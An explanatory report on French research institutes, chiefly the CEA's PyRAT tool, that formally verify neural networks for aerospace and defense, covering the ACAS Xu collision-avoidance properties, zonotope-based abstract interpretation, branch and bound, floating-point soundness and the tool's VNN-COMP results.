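# French research institutes building neural network verifiers for aerospace and defense

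## Background: the institutes, the verification problem and the collision avoidance example

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's outputs stay within stated limits for every input in a given set, or to find an input for which they don't. Engineers want such guarantees for systems whose mistakes can kill people, such as the software that tells one aircraft how to avoid another. In France, the CEA (the Alternative Energies and Atomic Energy Commission, a public research body) has developed a verifier, PyRAT, and an open-source platform, CAISAR, which turns an engineer's requirements into queries for PyRAT and verifiers developed elsewhere. Airbus and other companies have worked with the CEA on such proofs, and French institutes are helping draft the rules under which aviation authorities could accept neural networks on board aircraft.

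### The CEA and the other French institutes

The French state created the CEA in 1945 to develop atomic energy. It is legally an *établissement public à caractère industriel et commercial*, a public body that trades much as a company does, and it answers to the ministers for energy, research, industry and defense. The *Rapport d'évaluation du CEA* (2025), by Hcéres, the authority that evaluates public research in France, lists the duties the French research code gives the CEA. The first is nuclear research for national defense, in particular for the deterrent. PyRAT and CAISAR fit most naturally under a later duty, which is to make French industry more competitive by passing technology on to it.

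The CEA had resources of €6.57 billion in 2025, with €2.99 billion for defense and €3.58 billion for civil work, according to its *Rapport financier 2025* (2025). State subsidy covered 97% of the defense resources but only 37% of the civil ones, so a civil laboratory at the CEA has to seek much of its funding from other sources.

CEA-List, the institute where PyRAT and CAISAR originated, depends unusually heavily on outside money. It is one of three institutes in the CEA's technology research division and specialises in digital systems. Its *Rapport scientifique 2025* (2026) lists about 1,000 people, 200 industrial partners and a yearly budget of €137 million, 80% of it external. The external money includes funding from European and national research programmes as well as from companies. An older, undated profile by the Instituts Carnot network puts income from industry at €47 million out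 of €84 million. The network's members are public laboratories with the Carnot seal, a government label for good research partnerships with companies. CEA-List has held the seal since 2006, and it reports in *Proven excellence in research partnerships* that a quarter of its budget goes to exploratory research. This funding gives the institute a strong reason to build software that a client's engineers can use, and less scope to study questions that no client or programme will fund.

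CEA-List says it researches mathematical proofs about software because nuclear plants and railways depend on programs whose failure can hurt people and damage the environment, so operators need very high confidence in them before switching them on. This research began with ordinary programs, long before anyone proposed neural networks for critical tasks. PyRAT uses abstract interpretation, a method that analyzes a program's behavior on a whole set of inputs at once. In *Characterizing AI Trustworthiness through Formal and Empirical Methods*, a set of slides on the CEA's work, Chihani points to decades of use of this method on critical software and hardware. CEA-List now offers AI verification to the same kinds of customers, including partners in defense, energy and transport, through *A platform for responsible AI*.

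Several other French institutes appear in the cases below. ONERA is the national aerospace research centre, supervised by the defense ministry, and works for civil and military clients. IRT Saint Exupéry, in Toulouse, is a technological research institute, where company engineers and public researchers share projects, mainly in aeronautics and space. ANITI, also in Toulouse, is a university-led institute for artificial intelligence with close ties to the local aircraft industry. Inria is the national research institute for computer science and applied mathematics. Chihani notes that Inria and the CEA have jointly supervised a doctoral thesis on network verification, but Hcéres still advised the CEA to propose regular talks with Inria to coordinate their strategies. IRT SystemX, at Paris-Saclay, is a technological research institute for digital engineering. It coordinated Confiance.ai, a state-backed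 programme launched in 2021 in which Airbus, Thales, Renault and other companies developed methods for trustworthy AI with the CEA, Inria and both technological institutes.

### The verification problem

A neural network is a function N that takes a list of n numbers and returns a list of m numbers. It alternates linear layers, which multiply their inputs by fixed weights and add constants, with simple non-linear functions. The most common of these is the ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

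A property consists of a set X of allowed inputs and a set Y of outputs that count as safe. The verifier has to decide whether

N(X) ⊆ Y,

that is, whether every input in X leads to an output in Y. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, the CEA team's account of its own tool, use this definition. A verifier may answer yes, or no with an offending input as evidence, or it may give up and report that it does not know.

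Writing down X and Y is easy when the inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed. With images it becomes very hard, because nobody can say which combinations of pixel values amount to "a pedestrian". Researchers therefore fall back on local robustness, which starts from one given input x₀ and a maximum change ε:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε: argmaxᵢ N(x′)ᵢ = argmaxᵢ N(x₀)ᵢ.

The condition on the left allows each coordinate of x₀ (each pixel, say) to change by at most ε. The equation on the right requires that the class with the highest score stay the same. When the network outputs a quantity instead of a class, the requirement limits how much that quantity may change. The guarantee is modest because it covers only the neighbourhood of a single input, and it can hold even when the network's output is wrong at x₀ and throughout that neighbourhood.

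Testing can disprove a property by finding one bad input, but it cannot prove that the property holds throughout X, which normally contains infinitely many points. For a network with five inputs, testing a hundred values of each takes ten billion runs and still leaves the gaps between the grid points unexamined. These gaps arguably matter more for neural networks than for much ordinary engineering, because networks have a record of giving a correct output for one input and a wrong output for another that differs by a barely perceptible amount.

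Exact computation avoids the gaps, but the number of cases to consider can be enormous. Each ReLU is either active, passing its value through, or inactive, returning zero. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function, which standard solvers handle quickly. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) illustrate *Reluplex*, an early and influential verifier from Stanford, with a toy network of one input and two ReLUs whose output, max(0, x) − max(0, −x), always equals its input x. Two ReLUs have four combinations of states, but only two matter here because the ReLUs can never both be active. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰, and a verifier has to work out during the search which ones it can discard.

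No clever shortcut is likely to remove this obstacle for all networks. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which places it in a large family of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that stays fast (in time polynomial in the size of the problem) on every instance. Their proof turns 3-SAT, the textbook member of that family, into a question about a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU can then compute an "or":

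1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))

equals 1 if at least one of a, b and c is 1, and 0 if none is. Add up the results for k clauses, and the total reaches k exactly when all the clauses hold. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach k would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly as well. Since a network's inputs are real numbers, the proof also needs some extra ReLUs that confine each input to a sliver near 0 or near 1. Sälzer and Lange, in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), later repaired flaws in this argument and showed that the problem stays hard for networks with just one layer and for simple properties.

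These are worst-case results, and verifiers often do much better on the networks that engineers train. Still, the results influence the design of every tool in the field. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always reaches a yes or no answer given enough time. Hardness rules out neither in principle, but it can make complete verification very slow. A verifier can instead replace the exact N(X) with a larger set that is easier to compute. If the larger set fits inside Y, so does N(X). If it does not fit, the result is inconclusive, and the verifier must refine its estimate or stop without an answer.

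### ACAS Xu

Large airliners carry a system called TCAS that warns the crew of a possible collision. A newer family of systems, ACAS X, includes a version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, which advises the aircraft to turn left or right. Its developers first stored the right advisory for each situation in a lookup table. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a concern for the computers that aviation authorities approve for use on board. Katz and colleagues report that neural networks trained to approximate the table need less than 3 megabytes. These prototype networks have been the standard example in neural network verification since 2017.

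Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading relative to one's own, and the speed of each aircraft. It returns a score for each of five advisories, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict", meaning that no turn is needed, and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. The choice of network depends on the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, for which the developers chose nine values between 0 and 100 seconds. There is one network for each combination, 45 in total, and each has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers.

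Developers had already run the collision avoidance logic through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered that insufficient for continuous networks, for the reason given above, and wrote ten properties to prove instead. Property 1 concerns a distant and much slower intruder. The set X contains every situation in which

- the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away (about 17 kilometres),
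- one's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second,
- the intruder's speed is at most 60 feet per second.

The two angles may take any value. The set Y contains every output in which the score for clear of conflict, the "no turn needed" option, is at most 1,500. Low scores are better, so the property limits how badly a network may rate this option when there is plainly little danger. It does not require the option to have the lowest score.

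The other nine follow the same pattern, and most of them concern a single network.

| Property | Situation | What the network must do | Networks | Result with Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score clear of conflict at 1,500 or less | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| 2 | As in property 1 | Not rank clear of conflict worst | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Not advise clear of conflict | 42 | All proved |
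| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower | Not advise clear of conflict | 42 | All proved |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Advise strong right | 1 | Proved |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | Advise clear of conflict | 1 | Proved |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | Never advise a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Advise clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Violated |
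| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | Advise strong left | 1 | Proved |
| 10 | Intruder far away, another network | Advise clear of conflict | 1 | Proved |

For property 8, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table, a real defect that the developers planned to remove by retraining. For property 2, the networks strongly favoured repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder was far away, and the researchers decided after the fact that this behaviour was acceptable. A verifier checks only the properties people write down, and in these 35 cases the property was too strict. The results marked "proved" in the table are also slightly less than certain, because Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic and its builders limited the rounding errors without ruling them out.

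The 41 proofs of property 1 took about four and a half days of computing in total, a long time for such small networks. Computing time also grew quickly with the size of X. For local robustness around one test point, a proof took 6 seconds for a maximum change of 0.01 and about four hours for a maximum change of 0.1. Later tools are far faster, but networks that process camera images are also far larger than the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks, so good results on ACAS Xu do not carry over to them.

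The example is so useful because of the table behind it. For most neural networks, nobody has a full description of correct behaviour, but here, as Lemesle and colleagues explain, one can require that a network's decision always be among those the table allows. The ten properties cover only small parts of this requirement.

ACAS Xu has also helped different tools use the same file formats. ONNX is a common format that describes a neural network as a graph of operations, and VNN-LIB is the standard format for properties. VNN-COMP, the yearly competition of verifiers, requires both (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample to the property. For property 1, this is an input in X that gives clear of conflict a score above 1,500. The verifier proves the property by showing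 that no such input exists.

### What certification demands

Certification is the approval of an aircraft system by an aviation authority. For software, it depends mostly on evidence about the development process. The manufacturer writes requirements, refines them step by step into code, traces each piece of code to a requirement, and tests the program against all the requirements. For the most critical functions, it must also show that the tests exercised every decision in the code and each condition within it. Learned software fits this process badly because training sets the weights, and engineers cannot trace any individual weight to a requirement. Test coverage is also much less meaningful, because a network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and a single test can execute nearly all of them. ED-324/ARP6983, a joint document of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE, addresses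 this mismatch for aeronautical products that contain machine learning. A proof that N(X) lies within Y can supply some of the missing evidence, provided the authority also accepts that X and Y describe the right inputs and outputs.

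## PyRAT: how it proves a property of a network

The CEA has been developing PyRAT, the Python Reachability Assessment Tool, since 2019. It encloses N(X) in a larger set that is easier to compute. Most of its design serves to keep that set from growing so large that the check against Y fails even when N(X) itself would pass. Lemesle and colleagues describe the stages of a run in the September 2025 revision of their paper. PyRAT reads and simplifies the network, searches for a counterexample, pushes the set of inputs through the layers and returns a verdict. If the verdict is "unknown", it can split the problem into smaller ones and analyse each.

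### Reading and simplifying the network

PyRAT mainly takes networks in the ONNX format, with more limited support for PyTorch, TensorFlow and Keras models. Users can write the property in a VNN-LIB file, in PyRAT's own text format or in a few lines of Python. The simplest kind of property gives an interval for each input and a condition on the outputs. The condition can combine several comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". PyRAT treats the input as one flat list of numbers, so a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph becomes 150,528 intervals.

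PyRAT then simplifies the network in ways that cannot change whether the property holds. Many classifiers, for instance, end in a softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities. Softmax never alters which score is highest, so a property that concerns only the winning class does not need the layer. Max-pooling takes more work. This operation, common in image networks, keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, and verifiers handle it badly. An earlier tool called DNNV rewrote it with ReLUs:

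max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b).

The last two terms always add up to b, so the CEA team shortened the formula:

max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b.

Both formulas are correct for all a and b. But PyRAT usually has to approximate a ReLU, and the shorter formula has one ReLU while the longer one has three.

### Searching for a counterexample

Before it attempts a proof, PyRAT tries to refute the property. It draws random inputs from X and runs adversarial attacks, which search for inputs that push the output towards a violation. PyRAT runs each candidate through the original model, so any violation it finds is a real failure of the model and not a side effect of approximation. If it finds a violation, it returns the input and stops. Users can adjust the search or turn it off.

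This stage searches for counterexamples because, when set-based analysis fails to prove a property, it often cannot show whether the property is false or true but unproved. As with any test, finding no counterexample does not prove that the property holds.

### Boxes

If the search finds nothing, PyRAT uses abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for ordinary programs. PyRAT encloses X in a set with a simple shape. It then encloses everything the first layer can output from that set in another simple set, and continues this way to the last layer. The final set therefore contains N(X). The kind of simple set is called the abstract domain, and the precision of the analysis depends heavily on it.

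The cheapest domain is the box, which stores a lower and an upper bound for every value. Sums and products of intervals follow easy rules:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d],

−[a, b] = [−b, −a].

To bound a layer's output, PyRAT separates the positive weights from the negative ones. If x lies in [0, 1] and y in [1, 2], then 2x − 3y is smallest when x is at its lower end and y at its upper end, which gives −6, and largest in the opposite case, which gives −1. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its range on [a, b] is exactly [max(0, a), max(0, b)]. Bounding the whole network this way takes about twice as much computation as running it once.

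The trouble is that a box contains no information about how values depend on each other. Let x lie in [−1, 1] and consider x − x, which is obviously 0. The interval rules give

[−1, 1] − [−1, 1] = [−2, 2],

because they allow the first x to be 1 while the second is −1. Neural networks are full of such dependencies, since every neuron in a layer typically uses the same inputs.

The toy network from the Reluplex paper, max(0, x) − max(0, −x), shows what this does to a proof. Subtract x at the end, so that the output becomes

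r = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x.

This is 0 for every x. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that r stays between −0.1 and 0.1 when x lies in [−1, 1]. With boxes, each ReLU has the range [0, 1], and the calculation gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] − [−1, 1] = [−2, 2]. This range extends beyond [−0.1, 0.1], so the proof fails even though the property is true.

### Zonotopes

Zonotopes keep track of many of these dependencies. PyRAT writes every value as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise symbols, each of which can be anything between −1 and 1:

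xᵢ = βᵢ + αᵢ₁e₁ + αᵢ₂e₂ + … + αᵢₘeₘ.

The range of xᵢ extends |αᵢ₁| + … + |αᵢₘ| to either side of βᵢ. Different values share the same symbols, which records how they vary together. At the start, PyRAT gives each input its own symbol, so an input in [l, u] becomes (l + u)/2 + ((u − l)/2)e. For example, an x in [−1, 1] becomes e, and x − x is e − e = 0. Adding values or multiplying them by weights yields another sum of the same form, so zonotopes lose no precision in linear layers.

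They do lose something at a ReLU. If the input range is entirely positive, the ReLU leaves the value alone, and if it is entirely negative, the output is 0. The difficult case is a range [l, u] with l below zero and u above it. Such a ReLU is "unstable", and its graph has a bend that no single linear formula can follow. PyRAT encloses the graph in a sloping band:

y = s·x + c + c·e′, with s = u/(u − l) and c = −u·l / (2(u − l)).

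Here s is the slope of the band, e′ is a new noise symbol, and c is half the band's height.

Take x = 1 + 2e, whose range is [−1, 3]. The slope is 3/(3 + 1) = 3/4 and c is 3/8, so

y = 0.75(1 + 2e) + 0.375 + 0.375e′ = 1.125 + 1.5e + 0.375e′.

The lower edge of the band is the line y = 0.75x, which touches the graph of the ReLU at its bend. The upper edge, y = 0.75x + 0.75, meets the graph at both ends, at x = −1 and x = 3. A slope of 0.75 gives the thinnest possible band. With a slope of 0.5, the band would have to be 1.5 high instead of 0.75.

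The range of y is 1.125 ± 1.875, or [−0.75, 3], which includes negative numbers that a ReLU cannot output. The box domain gives [0, 3] for the same ReLU, so PyRAT runs both domains side by side and intersects their bounds. The tighter bounds can also help in the next layer. Suppose the next neuron computes 2y + 0.5 and applies another ReLU. If PyRAT used only the zonotope's bounds, the input to that ReLU could be as low as −1, and PyRAT would need another band and another noise symbol. The box's lower bound of 0 means the input is at least 0.5, so the ReLU passes it through unchanged with no further loss of precision.

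For the toy network, x = e and the two ReLUs become

ReLU(x) → 0.25 + 0.5e + 0.25e₁,

ReLU(−x) → 0.25 − 0.5e + 0.25e₂.

Subtracting the second from the first, and then subtracting e, cancels every term in e and leaves 0.25e₁ − 0.25e₂, which has a range of [−0.5, 0.5]. This is a quarter as wide as the box result but still too wide for the proof. This is also why the shorter max-pooling formula is more precise. DNNV's version contains ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b), and for b in [−1, 1] those two needless approximations add an error of up to 0.5 in either direction.

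Each unstable ReLU adds a new noise symbol, and every operation takes more computation as the number of symbols grows. In large networks, PyRAT therefore merges some of them. It could, for example, replace 0.25e₁ − 0.25e₂ with 0.5e₃. This keeps the range the same and the result correct, but loses any relation to other values that contain e₁ or e₂.

PyRAT builds similar bands for other non-linear functions, including the S-shaped sigmoid and the rounding steps in quantised networks. *CAISAR* (Girard-Satabin, Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the same CEA group, reported that PyRAT's bands for S-shaped functions outperformed similar domains in the verifier ERAN.

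### Checking the property

After the last layer, PyRAT compares the enclosing set with Y. Here too it has to avoid throwing away what the zonotopes recorded. Lemesle and colleagues give an example in which the property is y₀ ≤ y₁ and the analysis has produced

y₀ = 3e₀ + 2e₁ − 2,

y₁ = e₀ + 2e₁.

Taken separately, y₀ lies in [−7, 3] and y₁ in [−3, 3]. These intervals overlap almost completely, so they cannot settle which output is larger. But the difference is

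y₀ − y₁ = 2e₀ − 2,

which lies in [−4, 0]. It is never positive, so the property holds. To exploit this, PyRAT adds one more layer to the network before the analysis starts, and this layer computes the differences that the property mentions. The trick matters for most practical properties. All the ACAS Xu properties except property 1 compare the scores of different advisories, and local robustness of a classifier is likewise a claim about which score is highest.

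PyRAT can return four verdicts: "true", "false", "unknown" and "timeout". A "false" can come from the search for counterexamples or from the analysis. If the enclosing set lies entirely outside Y, every input being checked is a counterexample, and PyRAT returns one of them. An "unknown" means that the enclosing set was too loose to decide with the chosen settings, and it is not evidence against the network. With zonotopes alone, PyRAT would return "unknown" for the toy network on a property that the network satisfies.

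### Constrained and hybrid zonotopes

One way to tighten the set is to restrict which combinations of noise symbols may occur. A constrained zonotope has the same formula as an ordinary one, plus a list of conditions of the form

Aₖ₁e₁ + … + Aₖₘeₘ + bₖ ≥ 0.

For every unstable ReLU, PyRAT adds two such conditions, y ≥ x and y ≥ 0. Both are true of any ReLU, and they remove the part of the band below the graph.

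However, the range is no longer easy to read off, because finding the smallest possible value of one neuron now means solving an optimisation problem. In *Out of the Shadows* (2025), which describes a competing method from the Technical University of Munich, Koller, Ladner and Althoff point out that exact bounds take two linear programs for each dimension, which limits the use of graphics processors. Lemesle and colleagues also objected that standard solvers often ignore rounding errors, so a bound could be slightly wrong and invalidate the proof.

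Their solution relies on Lagrange multipliers. Suppose the neuron's value is β + α₁e₁ + … + αₘeₘ. Choose any multiplier λₖ ≥ 0 for each condition. Then

minimum ≥ β − Σₖ λₖbₖ − Σⱼ |αⱼ − Σₖ λₖAₖⱼ|.

Each condition requires a quantity to be non-negative, so wherever the conditions hold, subtracting λₖ times that quantity cannot raise the neuron's value. The minimum of the resulting expression over all values of the noise symbols, ignoring the conditions, is therefore at or below the true minimum. It is also easy to compute, because the expression is an ordinary zonotope.

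The smallest example is to minimise e subject to e ≥ 0, where e lies between −1 and 1. The answer is plainly 0. The formula gives a lower bound of −|1 − λ|:

| Multiplier λ | Lower bound on e |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 |

With a multiplier of 0, the condition has no effect and the result is the ordinary zonotope bound. A multiplier of 1 gives the exact answer. A multiplier of 2 is too large and makes the bound worse, but every row of the table still gives a correct lower bound.

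PyRAT looks for good multipliers with gradient ascent, the kind of step-by-step improvement that developers also use to train networks. The search can stop at any point without making the proof unsound, but stopping early leaves the bound looser than necessary. For the earlier ReLU with range [−0.75, 3], a multiplier of 1 on the condition y ≥ 0 raises the lower bound to 0. This matches the box bound, but unlike the box bound, the condition stays attached to the noise symbols in all later layers.

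Constraints do not solve the problem for the toy network, though. When x = 0, they allow one ReLU to output 0.5 and the other 0, so r can still appear to be 0.5.

Hybrid zonotopes remove the approximation. They add binary symbols, which can only be −1 or 1, so PyRAT can represent both straight pieces of a ReLU exactly. A layer of d ReLUs adds 4d ordinary symbols, d binary symbols and 3d constraints. For an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs, that makes 1,200 ordinary symbols, 300 binary ones and 900 constraints, which is easy to store. Once PyRAT has built this description, it can reuse it for many input sets. But checking a property is still difficult, because it means solving a mixed integer problem by searching over the settings of the binary symbols. Lemesle and colleagues write that the approach works only for small networks so far.

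### Splitting the inputs

When a single analysis returns "unknown", PyRAT can divide the problem using branch and bound. In the simplest form of this method, PyRAT cuts the input set into pieces and keeps a list of those it has not yet settled. It analyses the pieces one at a time. If the result is "true", the piece is done. If it is "false", the whole property is false and PyRAT stops. If it is "unknown", PyRAT cuts one input's interval into equal parts and adds the new pieces to the list. When the list is empty, PyRAT has proved the property for all of X.

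Smaller pieces help because fewer ReLUs are unstable on them, and the bands around the remaining unstable ones are thinner. The toy network needs only one cut, at x = 0. On [0, 1], ReLU(x) equals x and ReLU(−x) equals 0, so r is exactly 0. On [−1, 0], ReLU(x) equals 0 and ReLU(−x) equals −x, so r is again exactly 0. The proof takes three analyses, one of the whole interval and one of each half.

With several inputs, PyRAT has to choose which one to cut, and a poor choice can multiply the number of pieces. Cutting the widest interval is the obvious rule, but it fails when that interval hardly affects the output. The rival verifier α,β-CROWN offers this rule as an option, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) calls it naive branching. Some verifiers instead run the network on many sample points to find the input that affects the output most, but *Parallelization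 Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) notes that this sampling takes considerable extra time.

To choose which input to cut, PyRAT uses ReCIPH, a rule that Durand, Lemesle, Chihani and colleagues developed at the CEA and elsewhere (*ReCIPH*, 2022). After an analysis, the zonotope already contains coefficients that show how strongly each input influences each output. ReCIPH multiplies an input's coefficients by the width of its interval and cuts the input with the highest score. Suppose one input has a width of 10 and a coefficient of 0.1, and another has a width of 2 and a coefficient of 3. A rule that cuts the widest interval would choose the first. ReCIPH scores them at 1 and 6 and cuts the second, where there is much more uncertainty to remove.

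Durand and colleagues tested the rule on benchmark networks, including ACAS Xu, and on an industrial case. The rule reduced the number of pieces by a factor of 10 to 100 in the best cases and substantially shortened the running time. It also outperformed rules that use the network's gradient.

Reducing the number of pieces does not always make a proof faster. On ACAS Xu, Koller, Ladner and Althoff tried a different technique, which shrinks each piece before analysing it. The average number of pieces fell from 1,611 to 652, but the average time rose from 0.7 to 0.8 seconds because each step took longer. The slowest case did improve, from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds. ReCIPH largely avoids this trade-off because its coefficients come from work PyRAT has already done.

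No rule for choosing which input to split helps much when there are thousands of inputs. Halving each of the five ACAS Xu inputs once produces 32 pieces. Doing the same with the 3,072 inputs of a 32-by-32-pixel colour image would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces. Splitting a single pixel's interval changes almost nothing, because each neuron depends on many pixels.

### Splitting the ReLUs

For larger networks, PyRAT therefore splits on neurons. It picks an unstable ReLU and analyses the network twice, once assuming the ReLU's input is negative and once assuming it is positive. The ReLU is linear in both cases, so no band is needed. Each split restricts many of the network's inputs at once, because the neuron's input is a combination of them. Lemesle and colleagues trace the idea to Reluplex and say that every leading verifier now uses it.

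The analysis treats the assumption as a constraint on the noise symbols, which is where the multipliers help. In the toy network, assuming that the input to the first ReLU is positive means e ≥ 0. The smallest value of e under this constraint is 0, as in the table of multipliers, so −e is never positive and the second ReLU outputs 0. The result is r = e − 0 − e = 0. The other case works the same way, so splitting on the first ReLU is enough to determine how both behave.

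The choice of ReLU matters as much as the choice of input. PyRAT estimates how much precision it would gain by fixing a given ReLU and multiplies this by the ReLU's influence on the output. The estimate is fast but rough. For instance, it doesn't account for the fact that fixing one ReLU often settles others in later layers. Lemesle and colleagues list better estimates as future work.

ReLU splitting also makes the method complete, which means that PyRAT reaches "true" or "false" on any ReLU network if it has unlimited time. A network has finitely many ReLUs, so the splitting ends at the latest when all of them are fixed. At that point the network is linear, PyRAT's domains represent it exactly, and the best multipliers give the exact bound. In practice the guarantee is weak because there can be too many pieces to check within the time limits users set. It also does not extend to networks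 with sigmoids or other curved functions, which do not become linear after any finite number of cuts.

Rounding also limits completeness. If the true maximum of an output exactly equals the permitted limit, a verifier that rounds its bounds upwards to be safe may get a bound just above the limit every time and never finish the proof.

### Changes since 2024

The CEA team writes a short description of PyRAT for each year's VNN-COMP report, and comparing them shows how the tool has grown. In 2023, PyRAT used boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra and could split only on inputs, according to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak, Liu and colleagues, 2023). For larger networks it relied on graphics processors and a local search for counterexamples. The team entered it in eight of the benchmarks.

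The version in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) added constrained zonotopes and ReLU splitting. The team described this version as complete for ReLU networks and entered it in every benchmark. These additions were the largest change to PyRAT's method. Later changes mostly widen the range of networks and properties it accepts.

Kaulen and colleagues report that PyRAT added support for transformers, the architecture behind large language models, in 2025. The September 2025 revision of the PyRAT paper, however, states only that work on transformers and recurrent networks has started, and it leaves the results to future papers. Transformer support is therefore probably still at an early stage.

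The 2026 version of PyRAT can handle properties in VNN-LIB 2.0, a new edition of the standard format. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that the old edition could not express a property that involves two networks, or two runs of the same network. For example, an engineer may want to prove that a compressed network's output always stays close to the original's, or that an output never falls when a certain input rises. Zonotopes suit these properties well because, if both networks start from the same noise symbols, PyRAT can subtract one output from the other and the shared terms cancel, as in the comparison of y₀ with y₁. The 2026 version can also analyse many problems at once on a graphics processor.

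### Rounding errors and what a proof covers

Everything so far assumes exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with limited precision and round the results. The errors are usually tiny, but a proof that ignores them can be false. For example, a computer that keeps three decimals stores 1/3 as 0.333 and gets 0.999 when it adds three of these. A proof based on that result would wrongly conclude that the sum stays below 0.9995, when the true sum is 1.

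PyRAT has a sound mode that prevents this. For each operation, it rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up. In the example, it would represent 1/3 as the interval [0.333, 0.334] and obtain [0.999, 1.002] for the sum. The interval extends past 0.9995, so PyRAT would not produce the false proof. This rounding makes the bounds slightly wider, but they always contain the exact result.

PyRAT's sound mode runs only on ordinary processors (CPUs), because it requires control over the direction in which the hardware rounds, and PyRAT cannot change that setting on a graphics processor (GPU). Users can also switch the mode off on a CPU to save time. When the sound mode is on, a "true" result is a proof about the network's mathematical function. Otherwise, it is a proof only if rounding errors did not change the result, which is likely when the bounds clear the limit by a wide margin and less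 likely when they barely clear it.

The PyRAT team's public descriptions of the tool for 2023 and 2026 say that its floating-point soundness applies on CPUs. Those for 2024 and 2025 mention the soundness without this restriction, even though both also advertise fast GPU computation.

The restriction affects large networks most, because they need a GPU and small ones usually don't. Lemesle and colleagues found that on small matrices NumPy, the CPU library that PyRAT uses, is faster than PyTorch, which it uses for larger ones. An engineer can therefore use the sound mode with little loss of speed on a network like those of ACAS Xu, which is also the kind closest to use on board aircraft. For an image network, the only proof available may be one with this gap.

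Some evidence suggests that the gap rarely matters. In 2024, researchers in the United States built a benchmark by training networks with counterexamples that are hard for verifiers to detect. PyRAT was one of only two tools found to be correct on it, according to Lemesle and colleagues. Ladner and colleagues also report no incorrect results for PyRAT in 2026, when it ran on a machine with a GPU, whereas eight of the thirteen tools had at least one. These results are good signs for the quality of the software, but they do not prove it correct, because on most problems an incorrect "true" is discovered only if somebody finds a counterexample.

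Even in sound mode, PyRAT's guarantee covers the network as a function on real numbers, while the aircraft's computer does its own rounding, perhaps in a different order and at a different precision. The difference could matter if an output is very close to its limit. The organisers of VNN-COMP had the same problem with counterexamples. In 2026 they began to check each one in a single fixed software environment, with no tolerance on the inputs, and to put those that violate the output condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001 in a separate category. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that some borderline cases may still change category with the details of the computation. An engineer can guard against rounding differences by proving a slightly stricter limit than the system needs, with a margin larger than the onboard computer's rounding error.

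A client can check a "false" verdict more easily than a "true" one, because a "false" comes with an input that anyone who has the network can run to see the failure. PyRAT gives no comparable evidence for a "true", so the client has to trust that PyRAT, which is closed-source, contains no bug. Some researchers are working on verifiers that write each proof in a form that a much simpler program can check, and Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

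## PyRAT against university tools in the VNN-COMP competition

PyRAT is closed-source, so the best public evidence of how well it works comes from VNN-COMP, where the organisers run it on the same problems as its rivals, most of them from universities. PyRAT came third in 2023 and second in 2024, according to CEA-List's *PyRAT's successful performance in a formal verification competition*. It came third again in 2025, out of seven tools, and in 2026, out of thirteen.

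### How the scoring works

Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets none for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 for an incorrect result. It therefore gains from guessing only if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right. Tools get no extra points for speed.

The organisers group related problems into benchmarks and scale the scores on each one so that the best tool gets 100. On ACAS Xu in 2026, the best tools solved all 186 problems, and CORA, the Munich tool, solved 184 and scored 98.9. Every benchmark therefore has the same weight, whatever its size. One benchmark in 2026 had 12 problems and another had 1,080, so each problem in the smaller one counted 90 times as much.

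The teams vote on the benchmarks. Benchmarks supported by at least half the teams form the regular track, which decides the main ranking, and the rest form an extended track. All tools run on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Each team chooses one of three machines. One has 64 processor cores and no GPU, and the other two have fewer cores and a GPU.

### Proofs and counterexamples

α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, won in both 2025 and 2026. The table compares its regular-track results with PyRAT's, as Kaulen and colleagues report them for 2025 and Ladner and colleagues for 2026.

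| | PyRAT 2025 | α,β-CROWN 2025 | PyRAT 2026 | α,β-CROWN 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1,228.4 | 1,566.9 | 1,813.6 | 2,344.0 |
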